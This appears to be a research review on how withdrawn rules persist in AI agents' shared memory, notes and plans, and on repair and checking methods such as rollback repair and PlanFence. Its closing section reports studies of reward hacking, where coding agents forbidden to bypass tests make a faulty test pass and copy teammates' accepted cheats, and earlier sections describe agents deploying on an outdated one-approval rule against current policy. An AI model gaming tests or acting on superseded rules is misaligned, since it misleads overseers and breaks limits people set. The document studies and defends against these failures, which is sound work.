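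The published rates allow a rough check on how much the shared model matters. Suppose the reviewer's model were instead drawn at random from the nine, and took the old action as often as models did on average in that scenario. If $p_s$ is that average for scenario $s$, the chance that the reviewer joins an executor that has chosen the old action is

$$\frac{\sum_s p_s^2}{\sum_s p_s} \approx 75\%$$

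The same assumptions give a 19% chance that the reviewer takes the old action after the executor acts safely. Without the note, the reviewer actually did so 3.1% of the time, compared with 81.7% after the executor took the old action. Much of the agreement would therefore remain if the two agents ran on different models, because nearly all the models go wrong in some scenarios. Sharing a model seems to account for the rest, and its effect is clearest in how rarely the reviewer went wrong alone.

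Giving the deployment team's reviewer a different model would help somewhat, especially a more resistant one. But the average model followed the old deployment rule in 78% of trials, so a second model reading the same two entries is still a weak safeguard. It would be safer for the reviewer to read the rule from another source, such as the company's current policy file, or to use a filtered search. If only the executor's searches were filtered, the reviewer and the planner could still retrieve the withdrawn rule.

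### Keeping history or deleting it

The obvious solution to the trouble withdrawn rules cause is to delete them. In the tests where the researchers explicitly withdrew the old policy, langmem and cognee deleted it and did not return it afterwards.

Deleting a withdrawn rule removes the record that it once applied. Suppose a release that went out in September with one approval caused an outage, and a rule requiring two reviewers was introduced in October. An auditor who finds only the two-reviewer rule may conclude that the executor broke it. Deletion also makes mistakes harder to undo. If someone withdraws the wrong rule in mem0 by giving it an expiry date, they can restore it by clearing that date, but a deleted rule has to be written again from another source.

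Deleting a rule from memory also may not end its influence, because any copy or summary that an agent made before the deletion can still bring the rule back. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for removing information from AI systems, distinguishes between deleting a record, preventing a particular output and ending the record's influence.

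Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have personal data erased. Marking an entry as invalid is therefore sometimes not enough, because the entry still contains the data. A rule about reviewers contains no personal data, so a company can usually keep it.

A store can keep a withdrawn rule without returning it in agents' ordinary searches. It can hide old entries from those searches and let auditors ask for them, as mem0 does by default, or it can hold the history separately. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a service in which each memory contains the current text, and snapshots of its earlier states are separate records with their own expiry times. An agent that reads only the memory would then get the two-reviewer rule, and an auditor could open the earlier revision if it hadn't expired.

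A third option is to leave the archive alone and remove the old rule from what the model sees. *RAMPART* (Tomczak, 2026) describes a system that assembles each prompt from a list of text blocks, such as rules and tool descriptions. The blocks come from a library that the system loads at the start and never changes. An operator can remove a block from an agent's working list, which keeps it out of the next prompt but leaves it in the library. The operator can also roll back a run, which removes every block written during it.

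In a test of eviction, models called a tool in 100% of cases when its description was in the prompt and in 0% after the description was removed. This is strong evidence that eviction works for tools, since a model can't properly call a tool it has no description of, but it is less certain that eviction works for rules. Once "one reviewer suffices" is evicted, the agent won't read that block again, but it might still deploy on one approval out of habit or because its message history contains the rule. The tests also used fairly small open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

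A team using this design would have to evict the block from each agent's separate list. One agent's software can write directly into another agent's list, but by default the list's eviction process skips blocks that another agent wrote. The system also doesn't handle several agents writing to the same list at once. The library stays unchanged, so an auditor can still find the old rule there, but a new agent could also load it. The team would need to exclude the rule when new agents load their blocks, or move it to an archive that they never load.

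## Notes and summaries that carry the old instruction forward

Suppose the executor deployed a release in September, when one approval was still enough, and saved a note: "Release approved with one reviewer, as policy allows." In October, a human changes the rule to require two approvals, and an operator withdraws the old entry from the shared store. If searches filter out withdrawn entries, they no longer return the old rule, but they still return the note, because nobody withdrew it. A peer preparing the next release then finds both the two-reviewer rule and an example of a release deployed with one approval. It may treat the example as a precedent, deploy on one approval, and save a similar note.

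The note is also true, since the September release did have one reviewer. But the permission for that has since lapsed, and nothing in the note shows this.

### What later agents do with the note

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of such notes on Graphiti, one of the stores that had returned withdrawn policies in their main experiment. They used the same set-up, but whenever a first agent chose the old action, they added a note of its decision to the store. A new agent faced a related task at each of three later steps, using either the ordinary search or the filter that hides withdrawn entries.

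The researchers added the notes in two ways. In direct writing, they created an explicit record, as an application would if it logged every decision. In ordinary ingestion, they passed the decision to Graphiti's own software, which extracts the information it stores. The table covers only the 714 of 1,620 runs in which the first agent chose the old action.

| How the note was added | Notes left active | Later agents' search | Old action, step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
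|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | 356 of 356 | Ordinary | 98.0% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| Direct writing | 356 of 356 | Filtered | 71.6% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Ordinary ingestion | 22 of 358 | Ordinary | 81.8% | 85.5% | 82.9% |
| Ordinary ingestion | 22 of 358 | Filtered | 7.5% | 7.8% | 12.8% |

In the main experiment, the same filter had cut old actions on this store to zero. When the note was written directly, agents still took the old action in most runs despite the filter, because the note had no mark for the filter to act on. The store also held the replacement policy as a current record, so these agents apparently gave more weight to an example than to the rule in force. The experiment doesn't show why, but they may have read the note as an accepted interpretation of the rule or as an exception to it.

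The filtered rates rose from step to step, perhaps because some tasks resembled the noted decision more closely than others. The note itself probably didn't gain influence, since the later agents only read the store and made a decision, without adding notes. In a real team, each agent could save another note, and the experiment doesn't measure that build-up.

Under ordinary ingestion, the filtered rates were low because Graphiti seldom kept the note. It stored 43 of the 358 notes, then marked 21 as superseded without being told to. In the 22 runs where a note stayed active, the first later agent took the old action 19 times despite the filter. In the other 336 runs, it did so 8 times (2.4%).

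A team shouldn't rely on its software to drop such notes. Other stores may keep more of them, and a company that logs its agents' decisions in the shared store for auditors is writing to it directly.

The effect also appeared when agents could use simulated tools. In 62 runs, a first agent used a dangerous tool and left a note of its decision. A second agent, asked a routine question about operations, repeated the dangerous action in 42 of those runs with the ordinary search and in 13 with the filter.

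### How much of this is due to the note

Agents took the old action in 44.2% of trials on Graphiti in the main experiment, and in 98.0% after a directly written note. The difference doesn't measure the note's effect, because the two figures cover different sets of runs. The 44.2% includes every combination of model and scenario, while the 98.0% includes only runs in which the first agent had already taken the old action, which leaves out most of the combinations in which the model resists.

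Imagine 100 combinations, of which 44 always lead to the old action and 56 never do, so the overall rate is 44%. If testers keep only the runs where a first agent failed and then test the same model on the same scenario, the rate is 100%, even without a note. The real results were close to this pattern, since most combinations gave the same outcome in all ten trials.

The 81.8% under ordinary ingestion is a fairer baseline, because those runs also began with a failure but few had an active note. It is nearly the same as the reviewer's 81.7% in the earlier three-agent experiment when the executor had failed and saved no note. Compared with either figure, the note added about 16 percentage points.

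The note had a much larger effect with the filter on. The rate at the first step was 71.6% with a directly written note, compared with 2.4% in the runs where ingestion left no active note. When the search returns the old rule, most of the agents that would follow it do so without the note, so the note adds little. Once the filter hides the rule, agents get it from the note instead. A team that tests for this problem before turning on its filter would therefore badly underestimate it.

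### Old values that survive merging

Many stores merge related notes as new information comes in, which could either correct an old detail or preserve it. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this with a single assistant that remembers conversations and images. They picked questions the assistant had answered correctly and changed the relevant records to give a plausible wrong value. They then let the conversation run to its end, with the usual merges, and asked the questions again. In a comparison run, they only reordered the sentences in the same records.

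At the end of the conversation, 80% of the 133 wrong values were still in memory. The assistant gave a wrong answer in 45% of cases, versus 2% in the comparison runs. In 97% of those wrong answers, it quoted an altered record as evidence, so a reviewer who only checks that an answer cites its source would have approved nearly all of them.

The wrong values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when one did. This is a reason to save the two-reviewer rule explicitly rather than just remove the old rule. The saved rule may protect less well against a precedent than against a wrong fact, though, since most agents in the filtered runs on Graphiti followed the directly written note even when the current policy was also in the store.

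### Rules that agents draw from their own work

Agents can also turn a series of past tasks into a general rule. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error could survive this way after someone deletes the rule that caused it:

$$s_{\text{parent}} \rightarrow e \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{new}}$$

A stored rule guides an agent through a task, which leaves a record of the agent's actions. A model later draws a new rule from a batch of records that includes this one. If the stored rule contained an error, the new rule can repeat it. This repetition is called error reproduction.

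Suppose the executor has a stored skill, "deploy after the first approval", and uses it for five successful releases. It then reviews those releases and writes a new tip: "To avoid delays, deploy as soon as one reviewer approves." Deleting the original skill removes neither the tip nor the records of the five releases. Even if an operator finds and deletes the tip, the executor could derive it again from the records.

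The researchers' remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records of past tasks but no general rules. For each new task, the agent either reads relevant records directly or has a model write guidance from them, which it then discards. The researchers tested this with three models on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on tasks it hadn't trained on.

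Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of test tasks. Agents that stored only records succeeded on 53.5%, those that stored only rules on 49.0%, and those that stored both on 49.3%. The researchers also ran a version that wrote guidance in the same way but stored it for later tasks:

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
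|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing guidance hurt performance in these four settings, but the results don't show that reproduced errors were the cause. The guidance could also have been too general or crowded out more useful material. To look for reproduced errors, the researchers flagged a rule if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that didn't. In most of the six settings they checked, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 percentage points. But some rules may have been flagged because agents retrieved them for harder tasks, and *More Memory, Worse Agents* gives no group sizes for these comparisons. The researchers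 therefore treat the result as an association.

In a smaller test of good and bad advice, Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. It succeeded on 23% with no stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with incorrect ones. The drop from 23% to 20% is a single task, so the incorrect skills did little measurable harm. Correct skills helped a lot, so a team that discards all its rules could lose something valuable.

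Anti-Persistence also wouldn't solve the problem of the September note, because its design keeps records of what happened, and the note is one of them. The design writes some of its guidance from patterns in successful tasks, and five quick releases on one approval would probably count as successes. To keep the old rule from coming back, the records would have to show which releases satisfied the current rule as well as which ones worked.

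### Habits passed on without any rule

Agents may also pick up a habit from stored examples that contain no rule, though this is less certain. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested this with a preference for long answers. A source agent wrote four answers to each question, and a scorer that favoured length chose one to store. A second store held answers chosen by a scorer without that preference. A new agent then answered questions using examples from one of the two stores.

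Liu scored both sets of answers and calculated the Wasserstein distance between them, which is the average amount one set of scores would have to shift to match the other. With DeepSeek-Chat, the distance was 13.18 when the store merged entries without losing information, an idealised form of summarising. It fell to 2.03 when a model wrote the summaries, probably because summarising shortens long texts. So in this test, the habit spread even when summarising introduced no errors, and model-written summaries weakened it.

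The effect didn't appear in the other models. A newer DeepSeek model showed a distance of 0.00, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a single run. The length preference also barely changed the stored answers, which averaged 298 words instead of 290. Liu acknowledges that the biased scorer may have selected for other qualities too, such as fluency.

A second habit, citing authorities, did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The abstract of *Memory Contagion* lists a distance of 11.45 for it, but that figure comes from one exploratory run that Liu couldn't replicate. The 15 negative results are also hard to interpret, because in some runs all the candidate answers scored about the same however many authorities they cited, so the biased scorer had little basis for choosing among them.

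For the deployment team, this is much weaker evidence than the tests with decision notes. Those notes recorded the action that agents later repeated, and the effect appeared across a study of nine models.

### Repairing what came from the old rule

Anyone removing the old rule therefore also has to remove it from the records that agents based on it. Wang and colleagues propose a method for this called dependency-guided rollback repair. It starts from a failed run and one or more memories that someone has already identified as faulty.

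1. **Map the dependencies.** While the agent works, its software logs which memories, messages and tool results each step used, and which memories it wrote. The method turns this log into a graph, with links from each source to whatever depended on it.
2. **Trace forward from the faulty memory.** Everything that the links reach is a candidate for repair. A step doesn't become a candidate just because it happened later.
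3. **Look for independent support.** The method keeps a claim or plan if at least one of its direct sources is neither faulty nor a candidate.
4. **Clean the memory.** It deletes the faulty memory. It quarantines a derived memory that has no independent support and still contains a detail from the faulty one. Auditors can read quarantined entries, but agents can't retrieve them.
5. **Replay the affected steps.** It marks unsupported steps as invalid and reruns those that the final answer needs, in their original order and with the cleaned memory. It keeps the sound steps as they are and always generates a new final answer.

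In the deployment example, the faulty memory is the one-reviewer rule. The links might lead to the executor's decision to release, its note about that decision, and a tip based on the note. The test results don't depend on the number of reviewers, so the links wouldn't lead to them and the executor could reuse them. It would make the release decision again with the two-reviewer rule in its memory and find that an approval was missing.

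### Results against simple deletion

Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. In each case, they planted a fault that changed the agent's answer and affected at least one later step or memory. They gave every method the list of faulty memories. The approximate figure for lasting repairs in the table below combines recovery and recurrence as before.

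| Method | Recovered | Recurred on rerun | Lasting repairs | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every memory the failed run retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Wipe the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Rollback repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Rollback repair, rerunning nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

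Rollback repair did far better than deletion. In a second set of 50 tasks, mostly with several faults each, it recovered 68.0% of cases, compared with 10.0% for deletion. But the comparison doesn't quite test deleting only the faulty entry, because the deletion method removed everything the failed run had retrieved, including about a fifth of the sound memories, and missed some of the faulty ones.

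The method's advantage over a model that plans its own repairs is less clear. Rollback repair fixed more answers at first and needed fewer model calls, but more of its repairs failed later. In the end, slightly more repairs lasted when the model planned them. Repairs lasted best when nearly every step was rerun, which took about four times as many model calls as the selective version. The extra calls may well be worthwhile for a rule that many agents will read for months.

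The outdated memories, whose repairs often failed on the rerun, are the cases most like a withdrawn instruction. Those repairs may have failed because the researchers created the faults by restoring the old memory and removing the newer one that should have replaced it. A repair that deleted the old memory without recreating the newer one would leave a fresh agent with neither. The deployment team can avoid this by making sure the two-reviewer rule is in the store before removing what remains of the old rule.

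The main test also provides very little evidence about derived notes. The method found 143 derived memories that might need attention, but 141 had independent support and it quarantined none. It therefore made repairs mostly by deleting the known faults and rerunning the steps that had produced them.

The quarantine rule might miss the September note. It relies on a specific detail, such as a number or a date, that appears in the faulty memory but in no sound one. If a separate rule still allows one reviewer for test servers, the number one also appears in a sound memory. The method might then leave "approved with one reviewer" active even after correctly tracing it to the old rule.

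### What the repair needs to know

A human correction makes this method easier to start, because the human has already identified the faulty instruction. Without one, an agent has to work backward from a result that may look fine. Jiang and colleagues built a repair method that does this by checking the answer, then what the search returned, then how merges changed the records, and finally how the assistant wrote them down. On a benchmark of 1,711 questions, it fixed 94 of 467 wrong answers (20.1%) but broke 44 of 1,244 correct ones (3.5%). In the tests with planted wrong values, it found no error in two thirds of cases when it wasn't told that the answer was wrong. If every record contains the old rule, comparing the records with each other can't reveal that a human has changed the rule.

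Tracing forward depends on the recorded links. If the executor saves its note without recording that it relied on the one-reviewer rule, the trace will stop before it reaches the note. False links may cause the method to discard and repeat sound work. Wang and colleagues assume that the agent's software provides complete logs, and they don't try to reconstruct missing links from ordinary text.

A team would need such logs from every agent, with the same identifiers for shared entries and a record of the messages between agents. Without that record, if a peer learned the old rule from the executor's message and saved it as a new note, nothing would link the note to the original. Logging also has to start before the correction, while agents are still writing notes based on the old rule. For notes written before logging began, an operator could search the store for entries about approvals and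 check them by hand.

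## Plans made before the correction

Suppose the team has removed every note and summary that repeats the one-reviewer rule, and the executor has the two-reviewer rule in its prompt. The store still contains the planner's plan for the next release: "Deploy on Friday at one, once Maria has approved." The planner wrote it when one approval was enough. If the executor follows the plan, the release goes out with one approval, even though the executor has read the correction.

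The cancelled order that Chen and colleagues describe went out for the same reason. The executor had read the cancellation but followed a plan made from the previous version of the requirement. The researchers built PlanFence, a program that checks for this mismatch just before an agent acts.

### Current memory and a current plan

PlanFence compares three versions of each requirement. Every requirement has one owner, the only agent that may write new versions of it.

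| Symbol | Which version it is | In the shipping case |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ | The one the plan came from | $r_3$ |
| $C$ | The one in the executor's own memory | $r_4$ |
| $H$ | The one the owner has now | $r_4$ |

The executor's memory is current if $C = H$, and the plan is current if $F = H$. When an action depends on several requirements, the condition must hold for each one.

Neither condition implies the other. In the shipping case, the memory is current but the plan is not. The reverse happens when the planner reads $r_4$, writes a new plan $p_4$, and hands it to an executor whose own copy of the requirement is still $r_3$. Then $F = H$, so the executor's plan is sound, but $C$ is out of date.

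So refreshing an agent's memory can't repair an old plan. Refreshing changes $C$, but $F$ stays fixed because the plan came from what the planner read when it made the plan.

### How the check works

PlanFence needs to know what each plan came from. When the planner saves a plan, the application attaches the identifiers of the records it had put in the planner's prompt. It also declares which requirements matter for each protected action, meaning an action that can't go ahead until the check passes. The check then has five steps:

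1. **Note what the executor has.** PlanFence records the executor's own version of each declared requirement. This gives $C$.
2. **Follow the links back.** It starts from the plan and follows the links until it reaches a declared requirement. If $p_3$ came from a review note and the note came from $r_3$, it passes through the note and stops at $r_3$. This gives $F$. It blocks the action if a record is missing.
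3. **Query the owners.** Each owner returns its current version, which gives $H$.
4. **Compare.** If $F$, $C$ and $H$ all agree, the action goes ahead. If the executor's copy is out of date, PlanFence fetches the new one.
5. **Replan once.** After any mismatch, the model makes a new plan from the current requirement, and PlanFence checks that plan too. If it finds another mismatch, it blocks the action.

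In step 2, the search follows every branch, even after it has found a version of each requirement. For example, a plan might draw on $r_4$ directly and on $r_3$ through an old review note. A search that stopped at $r_4$ would pass this plan, but PlanFence finds both versions and blocks the action.

The comparison is stricter than it needs to be. Given $p_4$ and an executor that still has $r_3$, it triggers a new plan although the existing one is current, which adds one unnecessary call to the model.

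### Plans that outlived their requirements

Before testing PlanFence, Chen and colleagues ran 30 workflows without any check. In each, a requirement changed partway through. Only 3 executors had an outdated copy of the requirement, but 28 plans were based on the original version, so in 25 runs the executor had the new requirement and an old plan. It took the wrong action in 15 of those runs and the right one in 10. The researchers decided to measure this combination after looking at the runs. They had originally chosen to measure outdated memory, which turned out to be rare. They treat the result as a reason to investigate rather than as a test.

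S-Bus, the system for coordinating agents that write to shared records, already has a check that compares the versions an agent has read in its session with the current ones. When the session that made the plan also carried it out, this check caught all 30 changes. When a later executor inherited the plan, it caught none, because that executor's session had read only the new requirement. When the application also supplied the versions behind the plan, the same check caught all 30. PlanFence, which recovers those versions from the plan's links, caught 29, and the remaining trial timed out during start-up.

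The main live test used five agents running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on reservations, order fulfilment and software deployment. In each of 30 tasks, the researchers changed the requirement once, after the agents had planned but before they acted. An executor that only refreshed its memory followed the old plan every time, while PlanFence completed all 30 tasks. A comparison system that kept the same links in one central store also completed all 30, which suggests that the links matter more than where they are stored.

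Refreshing was almost bound to score 0 of 30, because that executor fetched the new requirement only after its model had chosen the action. In a fairer comparison, the executor received the new requirement first and chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks, yet the team completed none of them. A later agent, the auditor, was still working from the old requirement and followed each correct action with a wrong remedy. PlanFence avoids this by passing the checked requirement to the auditor. Similarly, if the executor in the deployment team waits for a second approval, a reviewer agent still working from the old rule could treat the wait as a fault and release the software.

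### What the check can miss

The check compares a plan with the owner's record, so it catches an outdated plan only if someone has updated that record. If the human tells only the executor about the second reviewer, the policy file still has the old rule, so $F$ and $H$ agree and a peer's old plan passes. The correction also has to be a new version of the requirement the plan used. If the executor saves "two reviewers from now on" as a separate entry that the application hasn't declared, the check won't cover it.

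Deleting the old rule causes a different problem. PlanFence has to open $r_3$ to identify the requirement it belongs to, so the store must keep old versions for as long as any plan depends on them. If an operator deletes the one-reviewer rule, the check blocks Friday's release without triggering a new plan. This is safe, but somebody has to work out why the release is stuck. Soft revocation keeps the old version, so the check can trace the plan and replace it.

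The application supplies the links and the declared requirements, so a requirement that its developers forget goes unchecked. Chen and colleagues advise recording everything that appears in the planner's prompt, since an extra link can cause an unneeded replan or a block but can't let an outdated plan through. A current plan can still be a bad one. In trials where nothing had changed, 2 of the 30 recorded decisions were wrong, and the check passed both.

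The live tests used one model family and one change per task. When a requirement changes repeatedly, a single replan often isn't enough. In a simulation where replanning took two seconds, the team completed 16 of 30 tasks when the requirement changed about once every four seconds, and none when it changed twice a second. Changes to unrelated records did no harm. A requirement can also change between the check and the action. This happened once in 252 actions, when the change came about nine milliseconds after the owner had replied. Neither problem should matter much for a rule about reviewers, because such a rule seldom changes.

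### Checking before acting or announcing every change

A team could instead announce each change to every agent as it happens. Let $\rho$ be the number of changes per protected action, $N$ the number of agents, and $c_a$ the amount of data in one announcement. Checking takes $\nu$ rounds of queries per action, with one query of size $c_q$ for each of the $d$ requirements. Per action, the two methods send roughly

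$$\text{announcing: } \rho\,(N-1)\,c_a \qquad\qquad \text{checking: } \nu\,d\,c_q$$

so checking sends less data when

$$\rho > \frac{\nu\,d\,c_q}{(N-1)\,c_a}$$

Suppose there are five agents and one requirement, each action needs one round, and queries are the same size as announcements. Then the methods use the same amount of communication when there is one change for every four actions.

Chen and colleagues measured both by replaying recorded decisions with five agents over simulated mobile connections.

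| Changes per action | Delay, announcing | Delay, checking | Data, announcing | Data, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms | 5.8 KiB | 5.8 KiB |
| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms | 11.6 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms | 23.5 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms | 65.8 KiB | 8.1 KiB |

The overhead of checking stays about the same however often the requirement changes, because the agent checks once per action. When the requirement changes once per action, checking sends less data than announcing the change but takes longer, because the agent has to wait for the owner's reply. The researchers' rule of thumb is to announce changes when there is at most one per action, and to check otherwise.

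Agents that announce changes still need links between plans and their inputs. In these tests, the announcing agents also compared each plan's recorded inputs with the announced versions. The announcements had to be prompt, too. At a rate of one change per action, 300 of 630 actions went ahead on outdated plans when agents sent announcements after every second step of work instead of every step.

By this rule, a team that deploys daily under a policy that changes twice a year should announce the changes. But checking added less than a quarter of a second, while a typical model call in the live tests took about 0.6 seconds, so speed is a weak reason to choose either method for deployments. Reliability is a better one, because checking also catches agents that were offline when the change was announced. However, checking prevents anyone from deploying when the owner can't be reached.

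### Withdrawing a conclusion along with its reason

Programs that withdraw a conclusion when the reasons for it fail are much older than language models. The computer scientist Jon Doyle developed one in 1979. It recorded where each piece of information had come from, called its justification, and used these records to trace the consequences of any change. Beck's (2017) review of the technique traces justification-based truth maintenance systems back to Doyle's work.

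A system of this kind keeps a belief as long as at least one of its justifications holds. Suppose the belief "Friday's release is ready" rests on "one approval is enough" and "Maria has approved". Withdrawing the one-approval rule removes the conclusion but leaves Maria's approval in place. If a second reviewer then approves, the belief has a new justification and is restored.

A system that checks only for contradictions would miss some plans that need revisiting. Perhaps the planner chose Friday because a single review takes half a day. That date doesn't contradict the two-reviewer rule, so the system would leave it alone. A system that tracks reasons would reconsider the date, because the reason for choosing Friday no longer holds.

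Truth maintenance systems also require justifications to be well-founded, so beliefs can't support each other in a circle. Agents can create such circles when they draw habits from their own work. For example, a tip to deploy after one approval might cite five past releases, while the notes on later releases cite the tip. Once the original rule is gone, those records support only one another, so a truth maintenance system would withdraw the permission to deploy after one approval.

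Such a system works forward from the withdrawn reason to everything that depended on it, as rollback repair does. PlanFence works backward from one plan when an agent is about to use it. Working forward finds every affected plan at once, but it requires access to every store that might hold one. Working backward requires only the plan's own links and the owners' replies, but an outdated plan can sit unnoticed for months, and the check protects only the actions that someone has set to require it.

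Researchers soon extended the technique to several agents, beginning with *Distributed Truth Maintenance* (Bridgeland and Huhns, 1990). *Multiagent truth maintenance* (Huhns and Bridgeland, 1991) presented an algorithm that keeps each agent's beliefs consistent and makes the agents agree about any data they share. *Belief Revision in Multi-Agent Systems* (Malheiro, Jennings and Oliveira) described a more permissive design, in which agents may hold different views of the same fact if each view has an appropriate justification.

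The permissive design would be too weak for a company rule. The executor could believe that deployments need two reviewers because a human said so, and a peer could believe that one is enough because it read that in the policy last week. Both beliefs would have a justification. The rule is shared data, so the team needs the stronger guarantee that Huhns and Bridgeland describe.

These older systems could track reasons because they recorded each inference as they made it. A language model produces a plan without a reliable record of which parts of its prompt it used. PlanFence instead records what the planner received, whether or not the planner used it.

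### Whether models withdraw plans unaided

An agent might not need this machinery if it could work out which of its plans a correction has undermined. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) tested a simple form of this. The model gets a list of prepared actions and an explicit statement of what each one depends on. After each new event, such as a revoked permission, a failed check or an order to stop, the model has to choose one of eight options for every action, including proceeding, verifying, declining and withdrawing. It should withdraw the actions that have lost their support, continue with the others, and resume a withdrawn action once someone has repaired the cause.

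Withdrawal recall is the share of newly blocked actions that the model withdraws. Three small open models each worked through 350 scenarios under three prompts, for a total of 3,150 runs. Recall never exceeded 0.06, and only one run matched the correct policy throughout. The table combines the three sets of scenarios under one of the prompts.

| Model | Blocked actions withdrawn, out of 754 | Wrong withdrawals | Runs with an attempted violation |
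|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33 | 39 | 78–95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 5 | 31–50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 83–93% |

Low recall doesn't always mean that a model went ahead with a blocked action. Qwen2.5-7B more often chose to verify or decline, while the other two models mostly proceeded. Verifying or declining avoided violations but also delayed work that was still sound.

The models had especially great difficulty with permissions that one agent had received through another. Under the rules in their instructions, revoking the original permission should also have stopped the actions that depended on it, but the models withdrew at most 4 of 55 such actions in one set of scenarios and 3 of 61 in another. In the deployment team, a peer might similarly keep using a release permission it received from the executor, even after a human has revoked the executor's own permission.

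Adding a checklist to the prompt made little difference, but training helped a lot. After fine-tuning on about 12,000 examples, Qwen2.5-3B withdrew 63% to 86% of blocked actions, depending on the set, but still attempted a violation in 30% to 53% of runs. Another version, trained on scenarios without alternative sources of support, wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had a valid reason. The version trained on scenarios that included them made none of those mistakes, so the choice of examples probably matters, although Abouzahra trained only one model on each set of examples.

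These results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The tested models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and some errors may come from the long instructions or the limit on reply length. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a larger and newer model changed its action in 28 of 30 tasks when it had the new requirement before deciding. Those tasks were also easier, each with one change and one action to reconsider.

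### Responses that stay stale after memory is updated

Larger models still have trouble when nothing in the request points to the change. In the benchmark by Chao and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of outdated facts when asked about them directly, but took the change into account in only 71% of cases when the request didn't mention the old fact. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76% and 39%. Both models did worse when the change affected the old fact indirectly, as a broken leg affects a plan to cycle to work. Gemini's scores fell to 69% and 55%, respectively.

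Reading a peer's plans for signs of the old rule won't reliably reveal such a failure. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) had GPT-5.5 extract the assumptions in an assistant's draft answers and check each one against memory. It caught the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions and in every answer to a question that took the old fact for granted, but in only 38% of answers to open-ended requests. For example, a list of weekend ideas for someone who has moved from Seattle to Austin may assume they still live in Seattle without saying so.

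Their remedy, StateAuditor, also works in the opposite direction, taking each fact that has changed and checking whether the draft fits the new value. A model proposes which facts have changed, and ordinary code confirms that the quoted evidence is in memory and that the new statement is later than the old one. If the draft relies on an old value, the system rewrites it.

Sun and He tested this on all 400 of the benchmark's scenarios, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts. The unaudited drafts scored 39.5%. An earlier version of the auditor raised the score to 68.6%, and adding the confirmed list of changes raised it to 73.6%. A control with the same evidence and the same number of model calls, but no list, scored 69.2%, so most of the gain from 68.6% to 73.6% came from the list itself. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the method brought no significant gain. The code confirms only where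 a statement came from and when, so it can accept a later remark that doesn't replace the earlier one.

The full system rewrote 80% of answers in cases where nothing had changed, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. A version that only made repairs rewrote 3% of them and still scored 72.3%. For a team of agents, the repair-only version looks more practical, because people asked to reconfirm the two-reviewer rule before every release will probably stop reading the question.

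All these tests used single assistants and facts about a user, not plans that one agent had inherited from another. But the assumptions behind an inherited plan can be just as hard to see. By the time the planner's instruction reaches the task ledger, it may read only "Release on Friday at one," which a search for "one reviewer" won't find. A recorded link to the old rule would identify the entry, and takes a fraction of a second to check. Without a link, an audit like StateAuditor's might still catch the problem, though it would take about five seconds per answer, going by Sun and He's measurements. Chen and colleagues point out that such an audit needs the old requirement for comparison, so it also works only if someone has kept that requirement.

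## Peers whose example brings the old behaviour back

Suppose an operator has removed the one-reviewer rule from the store, the notes and the plans, and every agent has the two-reviewer rule in its prompt. One agent still deploys after a single approval. The release works, and the team's log lists it as a success. The other agents read that log before their own deployments, so they have a recent example of a teammate breaking the rule without consequences.

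Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used 17 preregistered experiments to test how agents respond to examples like this. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. The behaviour that spread was reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

### A forbidden cheat in a shared record

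Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or write special cases for them, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

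In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software usually labelled each entry "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so cheats were labelled "accepted" and honest solutions "rejected".

Most of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat in the record, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. A single example produced most of this effect in a later experiment with a higher baseline, where 44% cheated with no accepted cheat in view, 96% with one and 100% with three.

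Even the 7% matters in a team, because other agents could copy a single cheat. If ten agents each independently had a 7% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat would be $1 - 0.93^{10}$, or about 52%.

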